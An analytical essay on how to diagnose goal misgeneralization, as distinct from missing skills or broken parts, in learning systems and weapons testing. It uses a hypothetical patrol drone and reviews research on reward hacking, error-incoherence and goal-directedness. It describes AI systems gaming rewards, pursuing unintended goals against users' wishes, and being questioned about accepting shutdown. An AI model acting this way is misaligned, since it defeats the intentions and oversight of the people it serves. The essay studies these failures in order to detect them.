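# Telling a Wrong Goal from a Malfunction: Behavioural Markers in AI Systems and Their Use in Weapons Testing

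## Wrong goal, missing skill and broken part: three kinds of failure

In a goal failure, an artificial intelligence (AI) system competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers or commanders intended. In a capability failure, the system lacks the skill or information to achieve the intended goal. In a malfunction, a component, such as a sensor, a piece of code or a motor, does not do what its makers built it to do. All three can look the same from the outside.

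Goal failures occur mostly in systems that learn. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train systems that act, engineers let the system try things, give each attempt a numerical score (the reward), and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent, instead of specifying the behaviour they want. Often several aims would have earned the same scores, so it is hard to tell from the training record which one the system will follow after a distribution shift, a change from the conditions it was trained in.

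The question matters in practice to armed forces, which formally measure whether their equipment works and is safe to field, a process called test and evaluation. When a learning system fails, the tester has to work out what went wrong before anyone can fix it.

### One missed vehicle

In an invented case, a company trains an unarmed patrol drone in a simulator to find a vehicle with an orange cross on its roof and hover above it. The drone earns a reward each time it does so. For convenience, the simulator's designers always park the vehicle at the end of a road. By the end of training, the drone succeeds on nearly every flight. The testers then change only the vehicle's position, parking it on the verge halfway along the road, and the drone misses it.

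The drone may have a malfunction, such as a camera that has lost its colour channel. It then flies along the road, detects no orange, and carries on until the road runs out.

In a capability failure, the camera works, but the drone never learned to search. In training it could follow the kerb until the vehicle filled the frame, so it never had to pick out a small cross from high up and at an angle. It therefore passes over the vehicle without detecting it.

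In a goal failure, the camera works and the drone can recognise the cross, but it learned in training to reach the end of the road, which earned full reward on every training flight. It passes the vehicle, steers around a power line and hovers over empty tarmac.

The flight logs could be almost identical, and the score sheet shows "vehicle not found" each time. The failures differ in what the drone would have done with a working camera, with more practice at searching, or with the vehicle in yet another place. To reveal these differences, testers have to create those circumstances through perturbations, which are deliberate, controlled changes to the system's inputs, surroundings or instructions.

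### Defining a wrong goal

Researchers call a learned goal failure like this "goal misgeneralization". *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines it with two reward functions. The intended objective, R, is the reward the designers trained the agent on. The behavioural objective, R′, is the reward the agent appears to optimise once conditions have changed. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent still acts capably in the new conditions but appears to optimise R′, and so earns little of R. For the drone, R is the reward for hovering over the vehicle and R′ would be a reward for reaching the end of the road.

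The difficult word is "capably". A drone that wanders at random also earns little of R, and an observer with enough imagination could invent some reward that its wandering maximises. To exclude such cases, Langosco and colleagues borrow a test that Laurent Orseau and others devised in 2018. It compares two explanations of a recorded path τ. On one, the path came from an agent, something that steers towards a goal. On the other, it came from a device, something that follows a rule without optimising anything. Each explanation gets a probability by averaging over many candidates:

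p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible rules d

Here η is the weight the investigator gives each goal or rule in advance. A system misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and, on average over its paths, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ).

The calculation worked as hoped in a small grid world. One simulated agent reliably went to the square where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that its path came from a goal-directed agent. For another policy, which had memorised a single route and got stuck when its starting square moved, the probability was 0.0674. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that sensible starting weights are hard to choose. The calculation makes the concept precise, but it is unlikely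 to be used on a drone over a town.

The sum also contains no check on whether the system could have achieved the intended goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that check and extend the definition to any learning system. They say goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, the system has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other one. The capability condition is the requirement that the system could have achieved the intended goal in the situation where it failed.

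Shah and colleagues provisionally say that a neural network "could have" done a task, or is capable of it, if engineers can tune it to do the task well in little time compared with training it from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a prompt (the written instructions to a language model) or briefly training the system further on a little data. Their example is a toy assistant that books flights by weighing cost, number of stops and whether a flight is at night. It is capable of picking the most expensive flight every time, because different weights would make it do so, but no choice of weights would make it minimise the number of daytime flights, because it has no feature that counts them.

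In this definition, "goal" means only that an observer can view the behaviour as performing some task well without further tuning. It does not imply an inner desire or stored plan. For their own examples, Shah and colleagues looked for a non-trivial task on which the system achieves a near-optimal score. "Reach the road's end" qualifies. If testers name such a wrong goal in advance and then test for it, it can be called a candidate goal.

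The two definitions differ on the drone that cannot pick out the cross from high up. It flies purposefully to the road's end and gets no reward, so it probably counts as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it counts only if a brief retraining would let it recognise the cross. Shah and colleagues' stricter definition seems better for testers, since a drone that cannot recognise its target needs practice at recognising it, even if it has other problems too.

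One trained agent in Shah and colleagues' paper shows both kinds of failure. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert partner that already knew the order. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which was a capability failure. The wrong-goal failure appeared when they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent navigated the obstacles as skilfully as before, but it kept following its partner and incurring penalties, even though its observations included its past reward.

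Checking the capability condition is harder than stating it. "Quickly" has no threshold. Tuning also changes the system under test: if thirty extra flights teach the drone to stop at the vehicle, did they uncover a skill or create one? Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, avoid tuning altogether. They measure a system's skills one at a time, calculate the score it would get by using them fully, and compare that with the score it actually gets:

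goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of skills − random score)

A value of 1 means the system fully uses its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. In one task, language models had to build the tallest possible two-block tower using a noisy measuring tool. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated 10,000 towers built with that accuracy. Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, did not fully use their skills, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task.

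A system can have a skill and no rival aim, and still not use the skill. A drone that makes one pass and stops looking might be an example. Its miss would meet the capability condition without being a goal failure. Requiring that a goal failure also be consistent with some other goal excludes such cases, which is a good reason for testers to name the candidate goal rather than infer it from a poor score.

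*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than an absence of goal-directed behaviour. The study therefore runs standard capability tests before altering the environment.

### What a goal failure can be mistaken for

An operator tells the drone to check the road for the marked vehicle, but the software that interprets the order keeps only "check the road". The drone then flies to the end of the road, apparently with purpose. A clearer order fixes a misread instruction like this one, but it doesn't change the behaviour in a goal failure. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned, before the COVID-19 pandemic, to book its user's meetings in restaurants. When she explicitly asks for a video call, the assistant understands her but still tries to persuade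 her to meet in a restaurant.

Logs of failed runs are often not enough to tell which of these happened. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when to ask for help, used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failures into types. In one type, which the paper lists as a way of failing within a capability, the agent redefines the goal from the outset. The model's labels agreed closely from run to run (0.928, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that the labels were consistent, not that they were correct, though the researchers also checked samples by hand. The label for redefining the goal fits an agent that misread the request, one that found the real task too hard, or one that learned a different aim.

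A badly written objective is a closer match. Suppose an engineer had rewarded the drone for reaching the end of the road, as a proxy for finding the vehicle. A drone that flies past the vehicle is then doing what its makers trained it to do. Researchers call this specification gaming, reward hacking or goal misspecification. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) cites a well-known example from OpenAI, in which an agent in a boat race earned points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, it drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, and collected the maximum score.

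Langosco and colleagues distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralization by looking at the training reward. A system that exploits a badly written reward scores high on it, while one that has misgeneralized scores low. Shah and colleagues describe the same difference by comparing what the designers want, the blueprint they build from, and how the system behaves. In specification gaming, the blueprint departs from what the designers want, whereas in goal misgeneralization, the system's behaviour departs from the blueprint.

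Both systems competently pursue a goal that nobody wanted, so both fit the plain definition of goal failure, and a behavioural test will often detect both. One needs a new reward and the other needs new training conditions, but telling which is needed can require the training records. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If such questions were rare in training, the model may have learned "be informative" when OpenAI wanted "be informative unless it does harm". But OpenAI had told the people who rated the model's answers to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have preferred answers like that one. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right.

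The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes misspecification from misgeneralization, but it discusses both in a part headed "Risks from malfunctions", together with ordinary unreliability. This use of "malfunction" is much wider than the engineer's, which refers to a broken part, and the difference could confuse readers who move between the two literatures.

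An adversary can also deceive the drone. Somebody who wants the vehicle left alone might paint an orange cross on a shed at the road's end, or broadcast a false satellite signal so that the drone miscalculates its position. The drone still has the right goal but flies to the wrong place, and it recovers when the false input stops. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive on autonomous weapons, requires developers to make AI-equipped systems resilient against adversarial attacks and spoofing, the feeding of false signals. (The patrol drone would fall outside the directive, which exempts unarmed platforms.) The causes of failure listed in the 2012 edition, as quoted by the defence news site DefenceTalk, include malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". A learned wrong goal is not on the list, although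 the list is explicitly open-ended and the last item could arguably cover it.

### Loud noises and aid convoys

Colijn and Podar (2025) apply these ideas to the battlefield through short scenarios in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a whitepaper responding to United Nations talks on such weapons. Two of the scenarios make good test cases for the definitions. Both are invented, so they are evidence of how people use the terms but not of how often such failures happen.

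In one scenario, a weapon system has the task of reducing enemy presence by minimising the sounds of gunfire it detects. It starts to attack any source of loud noise, including construction sites and celebratory fireworks. Colijn and Podar class this as reward hacking, which fits in one respect, because the objective uses detected gunfire as a stand-in for enemy presence, and a poor one. But fireworks are not gunfire, so the diagnosis also depends on whether the system's detector can tell them apart. If it can, attacking a fireworks party does not improve the score, and the system must have learned some broader aim that the objective never contained, such as silence, which would be goal misgeneralization. If it cannot, the system is pursuing a bad objective exactly as written but acting on a wrong label, and misclassification is part of the cause. Colijn and Podar write that the system interprets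 the noises as potential threats, which points to the wrong label. An investigator would want to know what the detector reported on the night of the fireworks, and whether the score improved after the attack.

In the other scenario, a surveillance drone ordered to identify and track enemy movements starts following humanitarian aid convoys, which it treats as suspicious. Colijn and Podar call this goal misgeneralization. As described, it is more naturally a misclassification, and a drone that cannot tell an aid lorry from an army lorry fails the capability condition. It would be a goal failure only if the drone could tell them apart, perhaps after a little tuning, and still followed the convoys, but the scenario doesn't specify this. Such a failure might occur if enemy forces always moved in columns during training, so that following columns earned the maximum score.

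Shah and colleagues would probably not draw the line so sharply. In an appendix, they suggest that some ordinary image classification errors are also wrong goals. One program distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. They describe the program as capable of detecting features in images but having the wrong goal of detecting snow. By the same reasoning, a drone that labels aid convoys as hostile because they travel in columns has the goal of detecting columns, so its error is both a misclassification and a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious, because they think goals and capabilities are difficult to separate in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples. The distinction is clearer in reinforcement learning, where capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment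 works and the goal to the reward.

If a system first labels what it detects and then acts on the label, testers can distinguish a wrong goal from a classifier fault by supplying the correct label by hand. If the control software receives "aid convoy" and the drone turns away, the fault lay in the classifier. If the drone keeps following, it has an aim that does not depend on the label. This test will not work on a system that converts camera images directly into steering commands, so testers have to fall back on tuning or on separate tests of skill.

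Colijn and Podar also argue that autonomous targeting can deliver its promised benefits only by sorting potential targets into categories. If so, misclassification is likely to be the most common reason a system selects the wrong target, and testers should rule it out before looking for rarer causes. Misclassification can also appear after a system is fielded. For example, a classifier loses accuracy if uniforms change and nobody retrains it.

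### When skill and goal fail together

Real cases may well be mixed. Hadshar, reviewing the evidence up to 2023, concludes that the distinction is clear in the abstract but often hard to draw in practice, because a wrong goal may bring a capability failure with it. Her example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions that learned from pictures in which a ruler often lay beside a malignant growth. It became more likely to call a lesion malignant when the picture included a ruler. The program is competent at detecting rulers, but on more varied pictures it fails at predicting malignancy, the one thing its makers wanted it to do.

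Hadshar draws the mildly reassuring inference that if a badly wrong goal usually leads to poor performance, developers will notice and are unlikely to deploy the system. She also reports that every example of goal misgeneralization she found came from a demonstration rather than a deployed system, with no real-world harm by that date. The inference holds only if somebody tests the system in conditions where the ruler and the tumour, or the road's end and the vehicle, no longer occur together. The drone, for example, had a nearly perfect record until the testers moved the vehicle.

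The overlap may have a deeper cause, which is that evaluating a target itself takes skill. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose targets to themselves and then estimate whether they can reach them. To evaluate a target, such an agent has to predict whether and how it could get there. If its estimates are poor, it will favour bad targets as well as pursue targets badly, and improving the estimates reduces both kinds of error. A tester should therefore not expect each miss to fit only one category. It is more useful to measure how much of the failure remains once the sensor works and the agent has demonstrated the skill.

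### Why the diagnosis matters

A new camera fixes the drone whose colour channel has failed, and practice at searching fixes the one that cannot pick out the cross. Neither fixes the drone that aims for the road's end, and either might entrench the problem. With a better camera, that drone avoids more obstacles and reaches the wrong place more reliably. Extra training flights with the vehicle still at the road's end do not correct the aim, because they reward the wrong aim as much as the right one. Some researchers argue that better planning can also make a goal failure worse.

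A different kind of training can help. Shah and colleagues built a small game in which an agent collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always about, kept gathering shields in 200-step tests even after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes experienced some monster-free play and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200. The longer episodes worked because they separated "collect shields" from "collect shields while there are monsters". Engineers can only separate the two goals this way if they guess which feature to vary, and Shah and colleagues regard anticipating all the relevant kinds of variety as a core difficulty.

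The failures also differ in how much harm they can cause. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incapable system risks accidents, while a capable system with a wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. In a small-scale example, the sphere-visiting agent did far worse than an agent acting at random because it followed its misleading partner.

Testers therefore need markers, which are observable features of behaviour that are more likely under goal failure than under the other kinds of failure. There are four main candidates. First, the errors are coherent and persist under disturbance, so the drone ends up over the same patch of tarmac in fog, in wind or after a push off course. Second, the system finds another way to the wrong place when something blocks its usual route. Third, its errors grow as it becomes more capable, whereas errors from missing skill would shrink.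 Fourth, it pursues the same wrong goal in unfamiliar conditions, such as along roads the drone never flew in training.

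## Whether errors are systematic or scattered

Suppose testers fly the patrol drone thirty times along the same road, with the vehicle parked in the same place, and it misses every time. Its error is systematic if it always finishes over the same patch of tarmac, and scattered if it finishes somewhere different on each flight. A drone that aims for the road's end should miss systematically, so coherence of error is the first half of the first marker. Testers can measure it by repeating the same flight, before they change anything in the test.

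### Splitting error into bias and variance

Say the road has four lay-bys, A to D. The vehicle is in A, and D is at the road's end. The testers record each flight as a list f of four numbers, with a 1 for the lay-by where the drone finishes and a 0 for the others. The correct list is y = (1, 0, 0, 0). The error of a flight is ‖y − f‖², the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. A flight to A has error 0, and a flight to any other lay-by has error 2, because two of the four numbers are off by 1. The average error over many flights is called the Brier score.

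Now let f̄ be the average record over all flights, and let E mean "average over flights". Since y − f = (y − f̄) + (f̄ − f), squaring and averaging gives

E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + 2(y − f̄)·E(f̄ − f) + E‖f̄ − f‖²

The middle term is zero, because deviations from an average cancel out. What remains is

error = bias² + variance

Squared bias is the distance between the average outcome and the right one. Variance is the typical distance between single runs and their own average. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use the split to define error-incoherence, the share of a system's error that comes from inconsistency between runs:

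error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Textbooks usually apply this split to a model trained many times, so the randomness comes from training. Hägele and colleagues instead run one finished system repeatedly, which a weapons tester can also do.

The table works through some possible drones.

| Drone | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always flies to D because it aims for the road's end | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
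| Always flies to C because its compass is off by a fixed angle | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks one of the four lay-bys at random | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Finds A on 90% of flights, otherwise flies to D | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Finds A on 90% of flights, otherwise picks B, C or D at random | 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.93 |

The random drone's average record is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so its squared bias is (¾)² + 3 × (¼)² = 0.75, and its variance is also 0.75.

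The drone with the bad compass has the same score as the drone with the wrong goal. So would a drone with a colour-blind camera, or one that never learned to pick out the cross, if it carried on to the end of the road each time. Low error-incoherence therefore cannot distinguish a goal failure from a constant fault or skill gap.

The last two rows show a less obvious problem. One drone has a single wrong destination and the other has three, but they score 0.9 and 0.93. If a drone misses on a share q of its flights, its error-incoherence is 1 − q when every miss ends at the same lay-by and 1 − 2q/3 when the misses are spread evenly over three. Both are close to 1 when q is small, so in a single situation with pick-one outcomes, a system that rarely fails will score high however it fails. Taking a ratio therefore only partly separates the type of error from the error rate in this case, though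 Hägele and colleagues write that it separates them. Testers can avoid the problem by listing where the failed flights ended.

The testers should also ask what the failed flights had in common. Perhaps the fourth drone flies to D only when low sun washes out the orange. If they sort the flights by glare, they get one group with no errors and another with an error-incoherence of 0. The score depends on what they hold fixed, and a wrong aim that appears only in certain conditions looks like noise when they pool the conditions.

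### The "hot mess" hypothesis

The measure grew out of an argument about how very capable AI would fail. In an essay, the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposes a "hot mess" theory, in which more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. A common fear about advanced AI is that a highly intelligent system will pursue a slightly wrong goal so single-mindedly that it causes a catastrophe. Sohl-Dickstein observes that this fear relies on an unstated assumption that more intelligent systems are also more coherent. Humans seem to be a counterexample, because they are the cleverest animals on the planet but are also inconsistent and self-defeating.

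To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists, most with backgrounds in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five raters then ranked all 60 by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

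This is weak evidence about machines. The raters agreed well about intelligence but often differed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot with suggestive results. He also offers the alternative explanation that people understand fewer of a clever creature's actions. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but harder to follow. Testers who judge by eye may likewise mistake an unfamiliar plan for confusion.

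A footnote in the essay restates the theory in terms that don't rely on impressions. The errors of a very intelligent system will be mostly bias if the usual fear is right, and mostly variance if the hot mess theory is right. Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, set out to measure which of the two dominates.

### What the experiments measured

The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all of which work through a problem in writing before they answer. All were available in summer 2025, and much more capable models have since replaced them. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (many subjects), 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being switched off.

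The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at every question. For the exams, they combined ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt with three attempts at each, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance in the model's output. For software, they ran the whole set 30 times and treated each automatic check of the repaired code as a separate outcome. They chose 30 after taking 100 samples per question from o3-mini, because averages over the whole exam settled by about the 30th sample, though scores for single questions kept changing as rare answers turned up. The same would apply to a single test scenario, where an outcome that occurs on one flight in fifty is more likely than not to be missing from thirty flights.

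In the main exam results, the models gave a probability for each option instead of picking one answer, so that they could express doubt. This choice can affect the score a good deal. A model that knows nothing and picks at random among four options has an error-incoherence of 0.5, like the random drone. An equally ignorant model that reports 25% for every option every time has no variance, an error of 0.75 and an error-incoherence of 0. The researchers ran both formats and found similar trends. Their headline figures use an error formula based on cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does, but the trends were similar with either formula.

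### Longer reasoning, more scatter

The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions, on every task and for every model Hägele and colleagues tested. The more steps a model took before failing, the more its failures varied from one attempt to the next.

Harder questions also take longer, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts were much less consistent. They found the same result on the software tasks when they split the attempts by number of actions.

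Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much a model may reason, had a different effect from a model happening to think longer. With a higher budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly on GPQA for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers think larger budgets may help models backtrack and correct themselves, but the companies do not publish how the setting works.

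The questions about the model's attitudes come closest to testing for goal failure, because a consistent wrong answer might reflect a consistent wrong goal. Error-incoherence grew with reasoning length on these questions too, though the results were noisier. In one example, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers about being disconnected on almost every attempt, but the researchers picked that example because its variance was among the highest in the set. Their detailed plots for the multiple-choice version also leave out the groups of questions that had no noticeable trend, so the pattern is probably less regular than it looks in the plots. In a second version, the models answered freely and the researchers measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The results for that version include every group, and with few exceptions the answers differed more as reasoning got longer.

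### Bigger models and harder questions

The results for model size are mixed. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model in the comparison, with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), reasoned about them. They then tested Qwen3 models of different sizes on each group. Bigger models made fewer errors of both kinds. Bias fell at about the same rate in every group, but variance fell quickly on the easy questions and slowly on the hard ones. The errors of bigger models were therefore more systematic on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest.

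Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more scattered on the hardest group. For Qwen3, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, and conclude that scale alone is unlikely to remove the scatter.

They also built a cleaner test, in which they knew the goal exactly. They trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical bowl:

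f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

Here x is the current position, b is the lowest point, and A sets the shape of the bowl. The bowl had four dimensions and curved fifty times more sharply in one direction than in another. A hand-written optimizer produced the training data, which consisted of 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each. The models ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. After training, each model had to descend on its own from 4,096 starting points, taking 2,048 steps from each.

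Larger models reduced their bias much faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. Small models tended to lose the correct path and stall, which limited their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over a long sequence. The models in this test always gave the same output for the same input, so the variance must come from the different starting points. It therefore differs somewhat from the variance between repeated runs in the exams.

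The experiment also contained no rival goal, since every path in the training data led to the same lowest point and no second feature could be mistaken for it. It therefore has little bearing on how often systems learn wrong goals.

### Averaging removes scatter but not bias

Combining several attempts makes errors more consistent. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same, so error-incoherence fell.

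For the random drone, averaging four picks at a time would cut the variance from 0.75 to about 0.19 and the error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Its errors would look more systematic, even though it would have no more information about where the vehicle is. Testers using the measure should therefore find out whether the system combines several internal attempts before it acts. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for systems that act in the world, because many actions cannot be undone.

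### Objections to the word "incoherence"

The paper quickly drew criticism on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), by the user RobertM, objects that the paper's definition of coherence has little to do with what people normally mean by the word. Under this definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent, and a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is highly incoherent even though it almost never errs. RobertM sees no reason to conclude that the second model would not pursue harmful goals.

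Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model. On the near-perfect model, he replied that high error-incoherence would still be good news, because any goal it pursued against its training would probably vary from run to run. This reply is reasonable, but the lay-by example is a reason for caution. A drone that flies to D on one flight in a hundred has an error-incoherence of 0.99, even though all its errors take it to D.

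Another of the paper's authors conceded in the comments that the name had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise description. The commenter distinguished this property from how many errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single attempt resemble one another, neither of which the experiments measured. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses "incoherence", which the researchers later changed to "error-incoherence".

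Consistency within a single attempt could matter a great deal for a weapon. A drone could, for example, pick a random lay-by at take-off and then fly there, avoiding every obstacle. Its errors would be scattered across flights, but on each flight it would competently pursue a wrong destination. One commenter on RobertM's post argued that such a system would be unstable, because a system that loses track of its objective between runs is also liable to lose track of it during a run. That seems plausible for long tasks but less so for a ten-minute flight.

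Another commenter pointed out that randomness is sometimes the best strategy. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and a patrol that always takes the same route is easy to ambush. Whether this undermines the measure depends on what testers record as the outcome. A deliberately unpredictable drone looks incoherent if they record its route, but may not if they record only where it finishes.

*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026), also on LessWrong, argues that the single figure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and different fixes. In the drone, a loose connector, a camera at the limit of its range and an ambiguous order could all produce scattered misses.

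### Does the evidence support the conclusion?

RobertM also argues that the paper emphasises its results selectively, since larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replied that there is a robust positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence in two of the three settings that compare them. But those two are the 2023 opinion survey and the bowl experiment. Only the third measures the errors of actual language models, and its results are mixed. The evidence about size seems to favour RobertM's argument.

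A separate critique on the same forum concerns the result about reasoning length. Its author accepts the correlation but doubts that the experiments show anything about the models. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a longer argument can support more. The questions would then make long attempts more scattered, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out, because the explanation applies within each question.

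This critique weakens the claim that long reasoning makes models incoherent, but it matters less to testers, who have to interpret the scatter whatever its cause. On either account, the errors from a wrong goal will probably look less systematic on a long mission than on a short one. Testers would do well to compare a system's misses with its ordinary scatter on missions of similar length.

Hägele and colleagues liken errors with low incoherence to classic misalignment, in which a system consistently pursues the wrong end. The most important objection for diagnosis is RobertM's argument that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a lack of propensity, meaning a lack of any tendency to do the right thing. The small models in the bowl experiment had a large bias because they could not follow the path, not because they had a different goal. Sohl-Dickstein wrote that he found the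 distinction confusing, because an inability can itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way.

RobertM is right, because measuring the bias term doesn't test whether the capability condition is met. The exams have the same limitation, because it is hard to name a rival goal a model might be pursuing when it gets a physics question wrong. Most of the experiments probably compare ignorance that produces consistent errors with ignorance that produces inconsistent ones.

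Hägele and colleagues divide bias further, into the gap between the system's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers intended. The second gap is specification gaming. They believe it was negligible in their tasks, but worry that as other sources of error shrink, it would come to cause most of the errors of capable systems with badly written objectives. So even on their own reading, the results shouldn't reassure anyone about a drone whose engineers rewarded the wrong thing. They also acknowledge that the measure needs a well-defined target, such as a correct answer or a passed test, which limits its use for studying open-ended or hidden goals.

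The wider forecast is that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. It relies partly on the theoretical argument that language models are dynamical systems, which move from state to state, and that very few such systems consistently optimise anything. RobertM replied that very few of them produce grammatical English either, yet training achieves that. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, and said he meant that every such property takes work to produce. But companies are doing that work, since they want systems that can complete long tasks reliably. The argument is therefore of little help in predicting how such a system will err.

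### What the score adds to a diagnosis

Error-incoherence is more useful for ruling out a stable wrong goal than for confirming one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of goal failures produce a low score in a fixed situation, and that half of all other failures do too, because many faults and gaps in skill are constant. If a tester initially puts the probability of goal failure at 20%, a low score raises it to about 32%, and a high score lowers it to about 2%.

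Testers can give the high score that much weight only if they have held the situation fixed, examined the failed runs separately, and checked that the system does not choose a new destination on each run. If the failed runs all ended in the same place, the overall score should not reassure anyone.

A low score makes guesswork and intermittent faults unlikely, which leaves constant faults, constant gaps in skill and wrong goals as possible explanations. Bench tests can check the compass, and separate skill tests can show whether the drone recognises the cross from the air. More flights under identical conditions would add little, because a drone with a bent compass and a drone with a wrong goal would both keep missing in the same way. The testers have to change the conditions, such as the wind or the takeoff point, and see whether the drone still finishes in the same spot.

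## Persistence when conditions are disturbed

A system is persistent if its behaviour converges on the same outcome from different starting points and after disturbances. If the patrol drone still finishes over the same patch of tarmac after taking off from ten different points, or after being pushed off course, something is correcting for the changes. That is better evidence of an aim than low error-incoherence, but many things with no aim are also persistent, and so are many broken machines.

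### Torpedoes, blood and marbles

The idea of recognising purpose by self-correction came out of wartime engineering. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces it to Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. They were most interested in behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls the next movement and signals from the goal restrain any movement that would overshoot it. A torpedo that seeks its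 target is purposeful by their definition. A clock is not, because its motion is orderly but has no final condition, and neither is a gun, because it works just as well when fired at random.

Purposeful behaviour can also lack persistence. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its movement on the way. Similarly, a drone that fixed its destination at takeoff and then flew without checking its course would miss if pushed, even though its goal had not changed. Faulty feedback can also cause a miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, overcorrects, and swings more and more widely until it misses. A drone that fails to return to the same spot may therefore still have a stable goal, right or wrong.

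Nagel (1977) developed a fuller account in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology*. According to Bedau's summary in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Nagel calls behaviour plastic if the system can reach the end by alternative paths or from different starting positions, and persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to changes that could keep it from the end. The standard example is the water content of mammals' blood, which stays at about 90%. When the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood and the muscles change how fast they release water into it. For testing, it is convenient to count different starting points under persistence and to treat detours around obstacles as a separate marker.

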